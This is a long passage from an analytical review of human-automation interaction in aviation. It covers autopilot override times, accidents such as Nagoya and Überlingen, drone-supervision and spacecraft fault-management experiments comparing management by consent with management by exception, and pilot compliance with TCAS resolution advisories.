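After waiting for the assumed response time, the pilot must be able to return the aircraft to a normal attitude by hand without a dangerous manoeuvre. The test shows that a pilot who responds within that time can recover, but it can't show that airline pilots respond that quickly or that one who takes ten seconds will be safe.

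The FAA also uses these tests to convert the override window into a height that crews can see on their instruments, below which they may not use the autopilot on an approach. For some simpler autopilots on approaches without vertical guidance, this height is at least 50 feet and at least twice the height the aircraft loses in the worst failure. If the aircraft dropped 60 feet in that failure before the test pilot recovered it, the crew would have to disconnect the autopilot by 120 feet.

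The assumed times are plausible for a sudden failure, because a jolt or a steep bank alerts the pilot and the remedy is nearly always to disconnect or overpower the autopilot. The times are a poor guide when an autopilot that is working as designed does something surprising, because the pilot may feel nothing at first and may not know which remedy will work.

The FAA treats slow failures differently. It lets manufacturers assume an altitude alert will draw attention to a vertical deviation in cruise, but warns that a sideways deviation may go unrecognised for a significant period unless the aircraft has an excessive-bank alert.

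The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement first proposed in 1999, describes a 1991 incident in which the crew of an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet saw failure lights for the navigation system. When they checked their instruments, the aircraft was already in a steep bank to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. Investigators found that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew would barely feel it. The FAA concluded that crews could not be relied on to detect bad autopilot behaviour from the feel and sound of the aircraft alone.

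The autopilot can also hide a growing problem by correcting for it. When ice builds up on the wings, a pilot flying by hand may feel the controls respond differently. An autopilot keeps compensating until it can do no more, then disconnects. The pilot suddenly has to fly an iced-up aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall. Rudisill describes a similar case from 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limits, and the aircraft fell into a dive from which the captain recovered. In both cases, much of the time available to override the autopilot had passed before the crew had an obvious sign that anything was wrong.

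Some delays in accidents and incidents have been much longer than the assumed four seconds. The crew near Cali took almost a minute to realise that their aircraft had turned east, away from the airport. The 737 crew whose descent didn't start also seem to have taken more than a minute, since their aircraft slowed by 90 knots and an airliner in level flight with its engines at idle loses very roughly one knot a second.

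These cases became known because the crews were slow, so they don't show how long pilots usually take. They also differ from the certification test, which measures time from the moment the failure occurs and includes a recognition time that the manufacturer and the regulator have agreed on, because these crews first had to discover that there was anything to react to. Still, they show that a realistic response time for quiet deviations can be more than ten times the one assumed for sudden failures. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, covered pilot response time in its recommendations on design and certification.

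### Surprise and startle

Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a bang. Surprise is realising that events don't match one's expectations, and it can develop slowly. Either can lengthen the time a pilot needs to diagnose a problem and decide what to do, and the two often occur together when an automatic system does something strange.

Rosenkrans (2015), in *Startle Update*, reports early results from MAN4GEN, a European research project that tested how airline crews cope with problems in flight. Crews in a Boeing 747 simulator began an approach with limited fuel and had to break it off because of the weather. A controller then gave them a new heading. When the pilot turned the heading knob, nothing changed on the panel or the display, because the researchers had disabled that function. The crew had to disconnect the autopilot and turn by hand. As they did so,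 birds struck the engines. One engine failed and two others began to surge, a disturbance in the airflow that makes a strange noise. The crew could stop the surging by reducing power.

The researchers had expected the crews to find this easy. Instead, 67 percent of the 747 crews followed the procedure for several failed or stalled engines, although their training called for a different one. More than half returned to the runway they had just left, where they now had a tailwind. Eight crews flew a similar scenario in an Airbus A320 simulator. Only three got the engines running steadily again, and two flew the rest of the way with the engines at idle. All crews in both simulators landed.

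These crews easily noticed that something was wrong because they could hear the engines. They then had difficulty identifying the problem and choosing a procedure. The results suggest that a crew may need more than one attempt at a diagnosis, and each wrong attempt uses up part of the override window.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to surprise, because no comparison group flew the same failures after a warning, and an engine problem right after an autopilot failure would be hard for any crew. The results were also preliminary. Sunjoo Advani, an engineer on the project, pointed to training as one explanation. Simulators usually present automation as either on or off, so pilots rarely practise with automation that fails slightly or drifts from its target.

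### The accident at Nagoya

As described earlier, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya on 26 April 1994 accidentally activated go-around mode and then pushed against the automation. The approach went wrong over 100 seconds, much longer than any of the certification delays. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives the sequence in enough detail to show which steps the crew managed and which they didn't.

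The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail of the aircraft, and its whole angle can change. The elevator is the hinged part behind it, which moves when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. Pilots and autopilots use the elevator for short corrections and the stabilizer for lasting ones.

| Seconds after the lever | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070 ft | The first officer, flying by hand, accidentally triggers the go-around lever. Thrust increases and the aircraft soon levels off |
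| 13 | 1,040 ft | Both autopilots come on |
| 31 | | The stabilizer has moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit |
| About 43 | | The autopilots are no longer in use, but the stabilizer stays where it is |
| 57 | 510 ft | The captain takes over and the elevator moves close to its nose-down limit |
| 66 | | Thrust increases sharply and the aircraft begins a steep climb |
| 80 | | The stall warning sounds |
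| 86 | 1,730 ft | The nose drops |
| 100 | Ground | The aircraft hits the ground beside the runway |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The captain noticed the mode change almost at once. He told the first officer, who had triggered the lever, to disengage it, and warned him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. He also told him to descend to the normal approach path. The first officer pushed the nose down, which corrected the path but did not change the mode.

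When the autopilots came on, they tried to fly the go-around. The FAA's accident summary, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, explains that the stabilizer moved towards its nose-up limit to compensate for the pilot's push. For a while the stabilizer and the elevator largely cancelled each other out, and the aircraft continued down towards the runway. The crew could see that the approach was roughly back on course, but they had no equally clear sign of how far the stabilizer had moved.

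This balance depended on low thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so an increase in thrust pushes the nose up. When the thrust rose sharply at 66 seconds, the elevator was already near its limit and had little travel left to counter the nose-up motion.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the autopilots were in use for only about 30 seconds. When the captain took over, no autopilot was moving the stabilizer, and he was pushing against the position in which one had left it. Rudisill's statement that the automation ultimately dominated the crew seems to reflect a common but mistaken impression that it fought them to the end.

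Disconnecting the autopilot was therefore necessary but not enough, because the crew also had to move the stabilizer back. The autopilots had taken 18 seconds to move it by seven degrees. If the crew could have returned it at the same speed, the captain would not have finished undoing the change until 75 seconds after the lever, and the steep climb began at 66 seconds. In the timing condition, the time to act includes the time it takes to reverse what the automation has already done. At Nagoya, that reversal time grew with every second that the stabilizer moved.

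As Rudisill notes, the crew could have let the autopilot fly the go-around. The aircraft would have climbed away, and they could have tried the landing again. They didn't need to understand the stabilizer to do this, and it would have been easiest in the first few seconds, before anyone pushed against the automation. The captain's correct diagnosis of the mode didn't save the flight because the crew tried to continue the approach, which the mode was designed to oppose.

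It is debatable whether Nagoya was a case of management by exception from the start, because a pilot accidentally triggered the mode. But the automation began moving the stabilizer without anyone requesting or approving it, and the crew could have overridden the movement if they had noticed it and known how.

### When automation makes failures easier to notice

Despite the cases so far, automation can help pilots detect failures. In the research on automatic landing approaches mentioned earlier, it did so as long as it lowered their workload and kept the feedback. A pilot who has to hold the aircraft on course by hand in gusty wind has little attention left for a slowly failing instrument. Rudisill reports that pilots generally like their automation because it frees them from tedious tasks and leaves more time for monitoring and decisions.

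Workload and feedback both matter. The crew of the 1991 airliner had a low workload in cruise, but the aircraft rolled so slowly that they got almost no feedback. An alert for excessive bank would have given them some. In its policy statement, the FAA encouraged manufacturers to warn crews about dangerous speeds, attitudes and trim before the autopilot reached its limits and disconnected.

One commenter on the proposal disagreed, fearing that more alerts would make pilots depend on them and watch the aircraft less. The FAA replied that other warnings, such as those for high ground, had improved safety and that alerts were meant to support a vigilant crew. This only partly answers the objection, because a warning can improve safety overall while making pilots check for themselves less often.

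Other commenters objected that an autopilot that had detected its own failure would have to stay on while it warned the crew, and the failure would keep affecting the aircraft in the meantime. They also doubted that designers could set the alerts early enough to be useful without frequent false alarms. The FAA accepted that the autopilot must still disconnect immediately when a failure requires it, with no warning first if the failure could not have been detected in advance.

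An early alert helps most with slow deviations. In the invented route example, an alert that drew the crew's attention after 30 seconds instead of 90 would raise their margin from 25 seconds to 85. In the fast pitch-up, the pilot notices after 1.5 seconds without an alert, so an alert could save at most 1.5 seconds.

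## How do workload, awareness and performance differ when the two modes are compared directly?

The studies of wrong clearances tested pilots only under management by consent, and the studies of unexpected mode changes looked only at automation that acts on its own. In a direct comparison, people must do the same task under both modes. Most experiments that come close had people supervise drones, control air traffic or manage faults on a simulated spacecraft, so their results may not all hold for two pilots flying one airliner.

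The results don't consistently favour either mode. One drone experiment favoured consent, but two later ones found no difference in performance. Research on automation in general is somewhat clearer. More automation usually improves performance while everything works, but may leave people less able to cope when the automation fails.

### Supervising several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) asked 12 people to supervise one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The participants used manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Under management by exception, the computer carried out its proposal unless the operator vetoed it within a limited time. The computer's suggestions were always correct for one group and correct 95 percent of the time for the other, and neither group knew beforehand how reliable the suggestions would be.

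Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, summarise results in which operators performed best and had the highest situation awareness under management by consent, although they didn't always rate their workload as lower. Under manual control, their performance fell sharply as the number of drones increased.

The advantage of consent over exception is harder to explain than its advantage over manual control. Perhaps people looked more carefully at a proposal when nothing would happen without their approval. But the two modes also differed in time pressure, because only exception had a deadline. Twelve participants in two reliability groups are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

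Ruff and colleagues (2004) then compared consent and exception with operators controlling two and four drones. This time they found no significant difference in performance or workload. In a follow-up with four drones, they varied the time operators had to veto an action under exception. Performance still didn't differ between the two modes, but shorter time limits raised workload and worsened performance.

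The operators' behaviour may explain why the modes gave such similar results. When the computer announced an action under management by exception, the operators usually carried it out themselves before the time ran out. An operator who presses the button five seconds into a 20-second countdown has approved the action, just as under management by consent. Similarly, an A350 pilot who starts an emergency descent before the countdown ends turns management by exception into delegation. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when people let the automation act.

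Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have evaluated the recommendations properly or may not have trusted the computer. Pressing the button early is consistent with both explanations, even though they imply opposite levels of scrutiny. An operator who distrusts the computer should look closely at each proposal, while one who wants to clear messages from the screen may barely look at all.

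Under management by exception, the time limit determines how many proposals an operator can check before the computer acts. Suppose that four drones make proposals at the same moment and that an operator needs six seconds to check each one, or 24 seconds in total. With a limit of 30 seconds, the operator can check all four, but with a limit of 15 seconds, the computer will carry out two of them before the operator has finished checking. Under management by consent, those two would wait for the operator's approval, which is safer only if the delay does no harm.

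The American Patriot air defence missile can operate in either mode. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, and in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to veto it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews typically left the missile in automatic mode. In March and April 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues argue that 15 seconds was too short to deal with the radar's known false targets or to establish whether an aircraft was friendly. The incidents show the danger of a short veto time, but not that semi-automatic mode would have prevented the launches, since a hurried operator might have approved them.

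### Awareness scores and wrong targets

Twelve students and military personnel took part in another drone experiment, which Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, designed around attacks on ground targets. Each participant supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Three participants used each version of the computer support:

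- **Manual:** a table of targets and times.
- **Passive:** the same information on a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule.
- **Super-active:** the timeline, with automatic arming and firing that the operator could veto up to 30 seconds beforehand.

The super-active version used management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active version as the closest to management by consent, but in that version the computer only suggested schedule changes. The operator still armed and fired the weapons by hand, so the experiment didn't test the same action under both modes.

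With 13 unexpected events, participants using the active version scored significantly lower than the others. They asked to postpone many attacks to prevent busy periods later, and these requests gave them more to do at once. They also treated warnings about the distant future as no less certain than warnings about the next few minutes. The problem was the advice and how the screen presented it, so this result isn't good evidence against management by consent.

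Participants using management by exception gave the best answers to questions about the current situation, though the differences between the versions were only marginally significant (p = 0.084). They were no better at predicting what would happen next, and they let the drones destroy more wrong targets than participants with the passive or active version. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the operator then had to stop the attack.

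Cummings and Mitchell see this as evidence of automation bias. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Participants destroyed only eight wrong targets in the whole experiment, and the number didn't differ significantly between versions. The manual group also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups, which complacency about automatic firing can't explain because the manual group fired every weapon itself.

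In a later analysis, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many drones one person could supervise. Leaving out waiting that is already part of the interaction, their model is roughly

number of drones = (time a drone can be left alone) ÷ (time to deal with it + time it waits for attention) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise five. If the operator also takes 30 seconds to notice that a drone needs help, the number falls to three. Cummings and Mitchell found that lost awareness reduced the predicted number by 36 percent even under management by exception. The same reasoning applies to a busy crew on a single aircraft whose autopilot, fuel system and radio all need attention, because a system that requires less work may still go unnoticed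 for a long time when it needs help.

### Faults on a simulated spacecraft

When automation carries out a repair, the operator can spend the saved time understanding the fault. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) found signs that people do this. Participants managed a simulated system that controlled a spacecraft's atmosphere. At the lowest level of automation, a computerised guide helped them find the fault. At the medium level, the computer diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair, which the operator carried out. At the highest level, the computer could also carry out the repair, subject to the operator's approval or veto.

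The support failed completely in 10 percent of the trials. While it worked, it helped people diagnose faults faster and more accurately, and they reported a lower workload. When it failed, people using the medium level slowed down more than people using the highest level, even though the latter had handed over more work. Records of what information people looked at suggest this was because those who didn't have to carry out the repair had used the time to examine the fault.

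The highest level of automation combined features of consent and exception, so the experiment can't show which is better. But the result weakens the argument that taking work away from operators always reduces their awareness. The result also depends on the display, because participants could use their spare time well only when they had information about the fault. A pilot whose display doesn't show what the automation is doing has less to examine.

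### Resolving traffic conflicts

*The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (Dao, Brandt and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which airline pilots saw their own aircraft and the surrounding traffic on a large screen and had to prevent aircraft from coming too close together. Dao and colleagues analysed the results of 12 pilots, after excluding five who had difficulty learning to use the equipment.

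Each pilot completed 48 trials of about three minutes, 16 in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, the pilot drew a new route. In the interactive condition, the computer proposed a route, which the pilot could accept or change. In the automated condition, the pilot could study the computer's route but had to execute it unchanged. The interactive condition resembled management by consent, but the automated condition wasn't management by exception because the pilot couldn't reject the route.

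After each trial, the researchers asked three questions about the traffic, and the pilots could consult the screen to answer them.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 72% | 18.2 s |
| Interactive | 69% | 19.6 s |
| Automated | 73% | 27.2 s |

The pilots answered with about equal accuracy in all three conditions, but they took significantly longer in the automated one. Dao and colleagues conclude that pilots keep better awareness when they take an active part in solving the conflict. The accuracy scores don't support this conclusion, but the response times do if a slow answer means that the pilot didn't know the information or where to find it.

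The order of the conditions could also explain part of the delay. Every pilot did the automated condition first, when the display was least familiar. Dao and colleagues found no significant improvement between the first and second halves of that condition, which makes practice a less likely explanation. However, the pilots then received training in drawing routes before the other two conditions, which may have helped them read the display.

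The interactive condition gave about the same results as the manual one. This suggests that a computer can propose an action without reducing the pilot's awareness, if the pilot can change the proposal. The results don't show how often pilots would catch a wrong proposal.

Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, compared similar forms of support for air traffic controllers at current, double and triple traffic levels. Automation reduced workload and improved safety and efficiency, particularly when traffic was heavy. But in the fully automated condition, the computer resolved the conflicts without a controller, so the comparison shows only how well the computer did the job. It is a reason to consider letting automation act when people can't keep up, but it doesn't show how well a person could supervise the automation or whether they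 could override a mistake in time.

### What the scores measure

Researchers often measure workload by having people rate it. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can also give people a second task, such as answering text messages, and measure how well or quickly they do it. Slow answers suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare.

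Neither reported effort nor speed in answering messages shows whether a pilot is monitoring well. Suppose one pilot checks every proposal against the map and the FMC, while another approves each proposal without reading it. The second pilot will probably report less effort and answer messages faster. Workload can fall because the automation has taken over work the pilot didn't need to do, or because the pilot has stopped doing necessary work, and the score may be the same in both cases.

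A low workload score isn't always a good sign, because Cummings and colleagues describe a curve on which performance is best at a moderate workload. Designers can't use the curve to determine how much work is right for a particular crew, because that depends on the task and the people.

To measure situation awareness, researchers may stop a simulation, hide the displays and ask questions about the situation. This tests what the person remembers, although a pilot doesn't need to memorise a number that is always on a screen. Dao and colleagues left the display visible partly for this reason. Researchers can also ask questions while the task continues, but answering them takes attention away from it. Cummings and colleagues add that people who expect questions may behave differently, for example by memorising details they would normally ignore.

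People can also rate their own awareness, but those who have missed the most may give themselves high ratings because they don't know what they missed.

Researchers sometimes use errors to judge awareness. If an operator lets a drone attack a cancelled target, the operator has probably missed the cancellation. Errors are closer to the harm that matters than awareness scores are, but they are rare and can have several causes. For example, the operator may have known about the cancellation but pressed the wrong button. In the drone experiment, the people with the best scores for understanding the situation still attacked more wrong targets than some of the others, so one measure is not enough.

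### Routine work and automation failures

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments. Johnson (2025) still cites it for the finding that automation improves routine performance but makes it harder to recover from failures. Most of the experiments used students, and only three used experts in the task.

Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions of automation within each experiment from least to most automated. A version ranked higher if it gave the computer more authority or also took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to calculate how closely this ranking matched the ranking of the results. A value of +1 means that the measure rose with each step in automation, −1 that it fell with each step, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

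| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Routine performance was clearly better with more automation, but awareness tended to be lower. When the automation failed completely and people took over by hand, those who had used more automation tended to do worse. In an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues with a simulated robotic arm, more automation went with better routine performance, lower workload and lower awareness.

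The results for failures and awareness are less certain than those for routine work. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for awareness. The evidence for a drop in workload is even weaker. The published p-value is 0.056, but the published t-value of −1.28 corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11.

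Tau also doesn't show how large an effect is in practical terms. Onnasch and colleagues counted only whether two versions differed significantly, so an experiment with just two versions could yield only +1, 0 or −1. A significant delay of one second would count the same as a significant delay of one minute.

Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also selected an action. The average tau in these six was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the automation chooses the action. This is plausible, because people who choose for themselves have to think about the situation. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a complete failure, with values of −0.82 and −1.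 Both came from a research group that included two of the people who carried out the meta-analysis.

Even if this finding is right, it doesn't favour consent over exception, because in both modes the automation selects the action before the pilot approves or overrides it. The finding is closer to the result of the earlier flight-planning experiment, in which pilots thought differently about a storm when the computer had suggested a route. On this evidence, designers who want pilots to stay aware should perhaps let them form a plan before they see the computer's.

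The meta-analysis also examined one kind of failure, in which the automation stops working and a person has to do the task by hand. A pilot who overrides working automation first has to realise that it is doing the wrong thing. A complete shutdown is usually easier to notice, so performance after one may be a poor predictor of performance when the automation follows a wrong instruction.

Other reviews have reached different results. Ernst et al. cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Hocraffer and Nam of 27 papers on people managing groups of drones, in which more automation seemed to improve both workload and awareness. One person can't follow every drone in a large group by hand, so automation may give the operator enough time to see the overall situation. Automation has less room to help this way in an airliner with a moderate workload. Results also differ in road research. Vasta and Biondi (2025),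 in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some researchers found unsuitable levels of workload with partly automated driving, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

Researchers disagree about whether such averages can guide design. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from interactions that can't be predicted from the parts. They prefer to study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that simpler and more detailed versions of it can answer some of the criticism. The averages are a useful warning of what might go wrong, but they can't replace testing a particular cockpit system with its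 own pilots.

### How reliable the automation was

A designer can weigh better routine performance against worse performance after a failure:

average gain = (chance that it works × benefit when it works) − (chance that it fails × extra harm when it fails)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that more automation brings a benefit of 1 unit on each flight when it works and extra harm of 1,000 units when it fails. It is worthwhile if it fails on fewer than about one flight in 1,000. The average gain is about 0.9 units per flight if it fails on one flight in 10,000, and the average loss is about 1 unit if it fails on one in 500. In practice, it is very hard to measure routine convenience and a possible accident on the same scale.

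The calculation also uses a fixed value for the harm from a failure, but that harm may grow as failures become rarer. People who have used an automatic system for a long time without trouble tend to check it less, so making the automation more reliable may also make a pilot less likely to catch the next failure.

Automation usually fails much more often in laboratory experiments than in airline flying. In Ruff's first drone experiment, about one in 20 of the less reliable computer's suggestions was wrong, and in the spacecraft experiment the support failed in one trial in ten. Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, exposed one group of pilots to failures in 75 percent of the test trials. Such high rates produce enough failures to analyse in a short experiment, but, like the planted conflicts in Olson and Sarter's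 experiment, they may also make participants more watchful than airline pilots are.

Dao and colleagues told their pilots that the detection of traffic conflicts was completely reliable. This made it easier to compare ways of solving a conflict, but it gave the pilots no reason to look for conflicts the computer had missed. Their answers can't show how well they would have monitored a less reliable system.

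### From a drone station to a two-pilot cockpit

Drone operators in these experiments spent much of their effort switching between aircraft. An airline crew flies one aircraft and knows its recent history, so it should need less time to understand a proposal from the automation. The crew can also feel the aircraft move. These differences probably make overriding the automation easier for pilots than for drone operators, at least when the automatic action is sudden enough to feel.

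A second pilot may also help by checking a proposal while the first continues to fly. None of the experiments above tested this, because each participant worked alone.

Real failures can also be much more complicated than the ones in experiments. Mosier and colleagues describe American Airlines Flight 1400, whose engine caught fire as the aircraft climbed away from St. Louis in September 2007. A light had warned the pilots of an open starter valve, but they weren't sure what it meant and didn't consult the relevant checklist. After the fire alarm, they interrupted the engine fire checklist several times for other tasks, and further problems developed in the hydraulic and electrical systems. In such a situation, a request for approval would have interrupted the crew again, but if the automation had acted without asking, they would have had another change to understand.

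The finding about short veto times probably applies to pilots, since anyone needs some time to read and judge a proposal. The advantage of consent in the first drone experiment is less likely to apply to pilots, because Ruff and colleagues didn't find it again even with drones. To learn how the modes compare in airliners, researchers would need to give two-pilot crews the same proposals under both. Errors would have to be rare, and the crews would need enough time in the simulator to stop expecting them.

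| Study | Task | Participants | Reliability | Outcome | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) | Supervising one, two or four drones | 12 people | Suggestions 100% or 95% correct | Best performance and awareness under consent | Yes, the 2004 experiments found no advantage |
| Ruff and colleagues (2004), first experiment | Supervising two or four drones | Number not given by Mitchell and colleagues | Not given by Mitchell and colleagues | No difference in performance or workload between consent and exception | Yes, with the 2002 experiment |
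| Ruff and colleagues (2004), second experiment | Supervising four drones with different veto times | Number not given by Mitchell and colleagues | Not given by Mitchell and colleagues | No difference in performance between modes, but short veto times raised workload and worsened performance | Yes, with the 2002 experiment |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Attacking targets with four drones | 12 people, three per version | Automatic firing didn't allow for cancelled targets | Under exception, better understanding of the current situation but more wrong targets than with the two middle versions | Yes, between awareness scores and errors |
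| Lorenz and colleagues | Managing spacecraft faults | Operators of a simulated system | Support failed in 10% of trials | After a failure, the medium level did worse than the highest | Yes, with the average in the meta-analysis |
| Dao and colleagues | Resolving traffic conflicts from the cockpit | 12 airline pilots | Conflict detection described as 100% reliable | Equal accuracy, but slower answers when pilots couldn't change the route | Yes, between accuracy and speed |
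| Homola | Resolving traffic conflicts on the ground | Air traffic controllers | The computer checked its solutions for new conflicts | Automation improved safety and efficiency and lowered workload | No, it fits the meta-analysis on routine work |
| Onnasch and colleagues (2014) | Various | 18 experiments, mostly with students | Working automation compared with complete failure | More automation helped routine work and tended to harm performance after a failure | Yes, Hocraffer and Nam found better awareness with more automation |

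## When should the automation ask, and when should it act?

The experiments don't consistently favour management by consent or management by exception, but the airline pilots Olson and Sarter surveyed strongly preferred consent. The reason they gave most often was that it kept them in control. The survey, whose results were published in 1998 and 2000, asked 206 pilots about 15 scenarios and five ways of implementing a future cockpit system.

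Pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less important. During a busy descent, for example, a crew might be happy for the automation to change a radio frequency by itself but still want to approve a new altitude. However, busy pilots are more likely to miss a wrong action under either mode, so neither clearly solves the problem of high workload.

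Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 percent had been surprised by automation. Many found it too hard to override, too easy, or both. An override is too easy if a pilot can trigger it by accident, for example by bumping the control column and disconnecting the autopilot. Olson reports that more than 75 percent of the override problems involved reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control. In those cases the pilot wants the automation to keep flying but do something else, so a disconnect button doesn't solve the problem.

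These answers show what pilots want, not how well they perform. Olson found that pilots in the simulator often failed to detect a conflict before consenting to it. Pilots' preferences still matter to a designer, because pilots may switch off a system they dislike or approve its proposals without reading them. But a pilot can feel in control while approving a mistake, so designers must also consider what happens to the aircraft when they choose a mode.

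### Avoiding another aircraft

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to work out whether one of them is on a collision course. It first gives a traffic advisory, which shows the crew where to look. If the danger continues, it gives a resolution advisory such as "climb", "descend" or "level off", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advice so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

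On most airliners, a pilot flies this manoeuvre by hand. That leaves more to the pilot than management by consent does, because the pilot must carry out the action as well as agree to it.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their TCAS instruction to climb. The 757 crew also descended, following their own TCAS instruction, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. Airbus' *Preventing mid air collisions with smart automation* (2023) recounts that international and national authorities responded to such inconsistent reactions by giving TCAS instructions precedence over those of controllers.

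Even an ideal response by hand takes time. International guidance expects a pilot to react within five seconds and then accelerate the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose TCAS tells the crew of a level aircraft to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second:

time to reach the descent rate = 25 ÷ (0.25 × 32.2) ≈ 3.1 seconds

total time = 5 + 3.1 = 8.1 seconds

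### How often pilots follow the advice

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, compared real responses with this standard in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They used radar recordings from more than nine million flight hours over Europe and analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

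They judged the responses in two ways. Under the stricter method, the aircraft had to reach the required vertical speed within eight seconds, and pilots followed 37.9 percent of the advisories. The more lenient method allowed for a five-second reaction and the limit on acceleration, so a pilot could get credit before the aircraft reached the required speed. Under this method, pilots followed 55 percent. The table shows the lenient method's results after eight seconds, calculated from the published counts.

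| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite direction | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | Under 1% | 5% |

More time didn't solve the problem. By the more lenient method, 53.7 percent of responses were correct after 12 seconds, about the same as before.

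*What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), the first edition of the study, made pilots look worse than this, reporting that they had flown 34 percent of advisories in the opposite direction. Most of those pilots were probably slow to respond rather than responding wrongly. An aircraft that is climbing at more than 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, and the strict method counts this as an opposite response. For level-off advisories given mainly to climbing aircraft, the share of opposite responses fell from 42.3 percent after eight seconds to 13.7 percent after 16.

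The consequences are harder to measure. In close encounters with a climb advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 625 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed it and 297 feet when the pilot didn't respond. But pilots followed the advisory in only two of these encounters and didn't respond in 17. In one of the 17, the aircraft passed 24 feet apart vertically. Average vertical separation was also greater when pilots followed descend advisories, but again there were few cases.

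Pilots sometimes choose not to respond. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said that 15 percent of advisories were not followed. The main reason, given in 45 percent of these cases, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. A pilot who sees the traffic may have good reason to stay on course, but may also be misjudging its path or looking at the wrong aircraft.

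Pilots also get little practice in flight. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Part of the difficulty is the manual response to an advisory. FlightGlobal explains that the crew must disconnect the autopilot, look at an indicator they rarely use and make a delicate correction, and that pilots often overreact. Airbus therefore linked TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer. If the autopilot is on, it flies the advisory while the crew monitors. If it is off, the pilot follows the flight director by hand.

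With the autopilot on, this is management by exception, and a pilot can stop the manoeuvre by disconnecting the autopilot. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* reports that all A350s and A380s have the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in service had it.

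In a 2011 trial in Toulouse, an automatic response began within four seconds, according to SESAR's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*. SESAR is the European research programme for air traffic management, and ACAS is the international name for systems such as TCAS. SESAR concluded that extending the function to all aircraft would make responses more consistent and safer than manual flying. Airbus helped write SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, which makes the case for the extension, so independent data from airline service would be valuable. The EUROCONTROL study doesn't include such data, because it doesn't separate aircraft with the function from those without it. It found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft in general.

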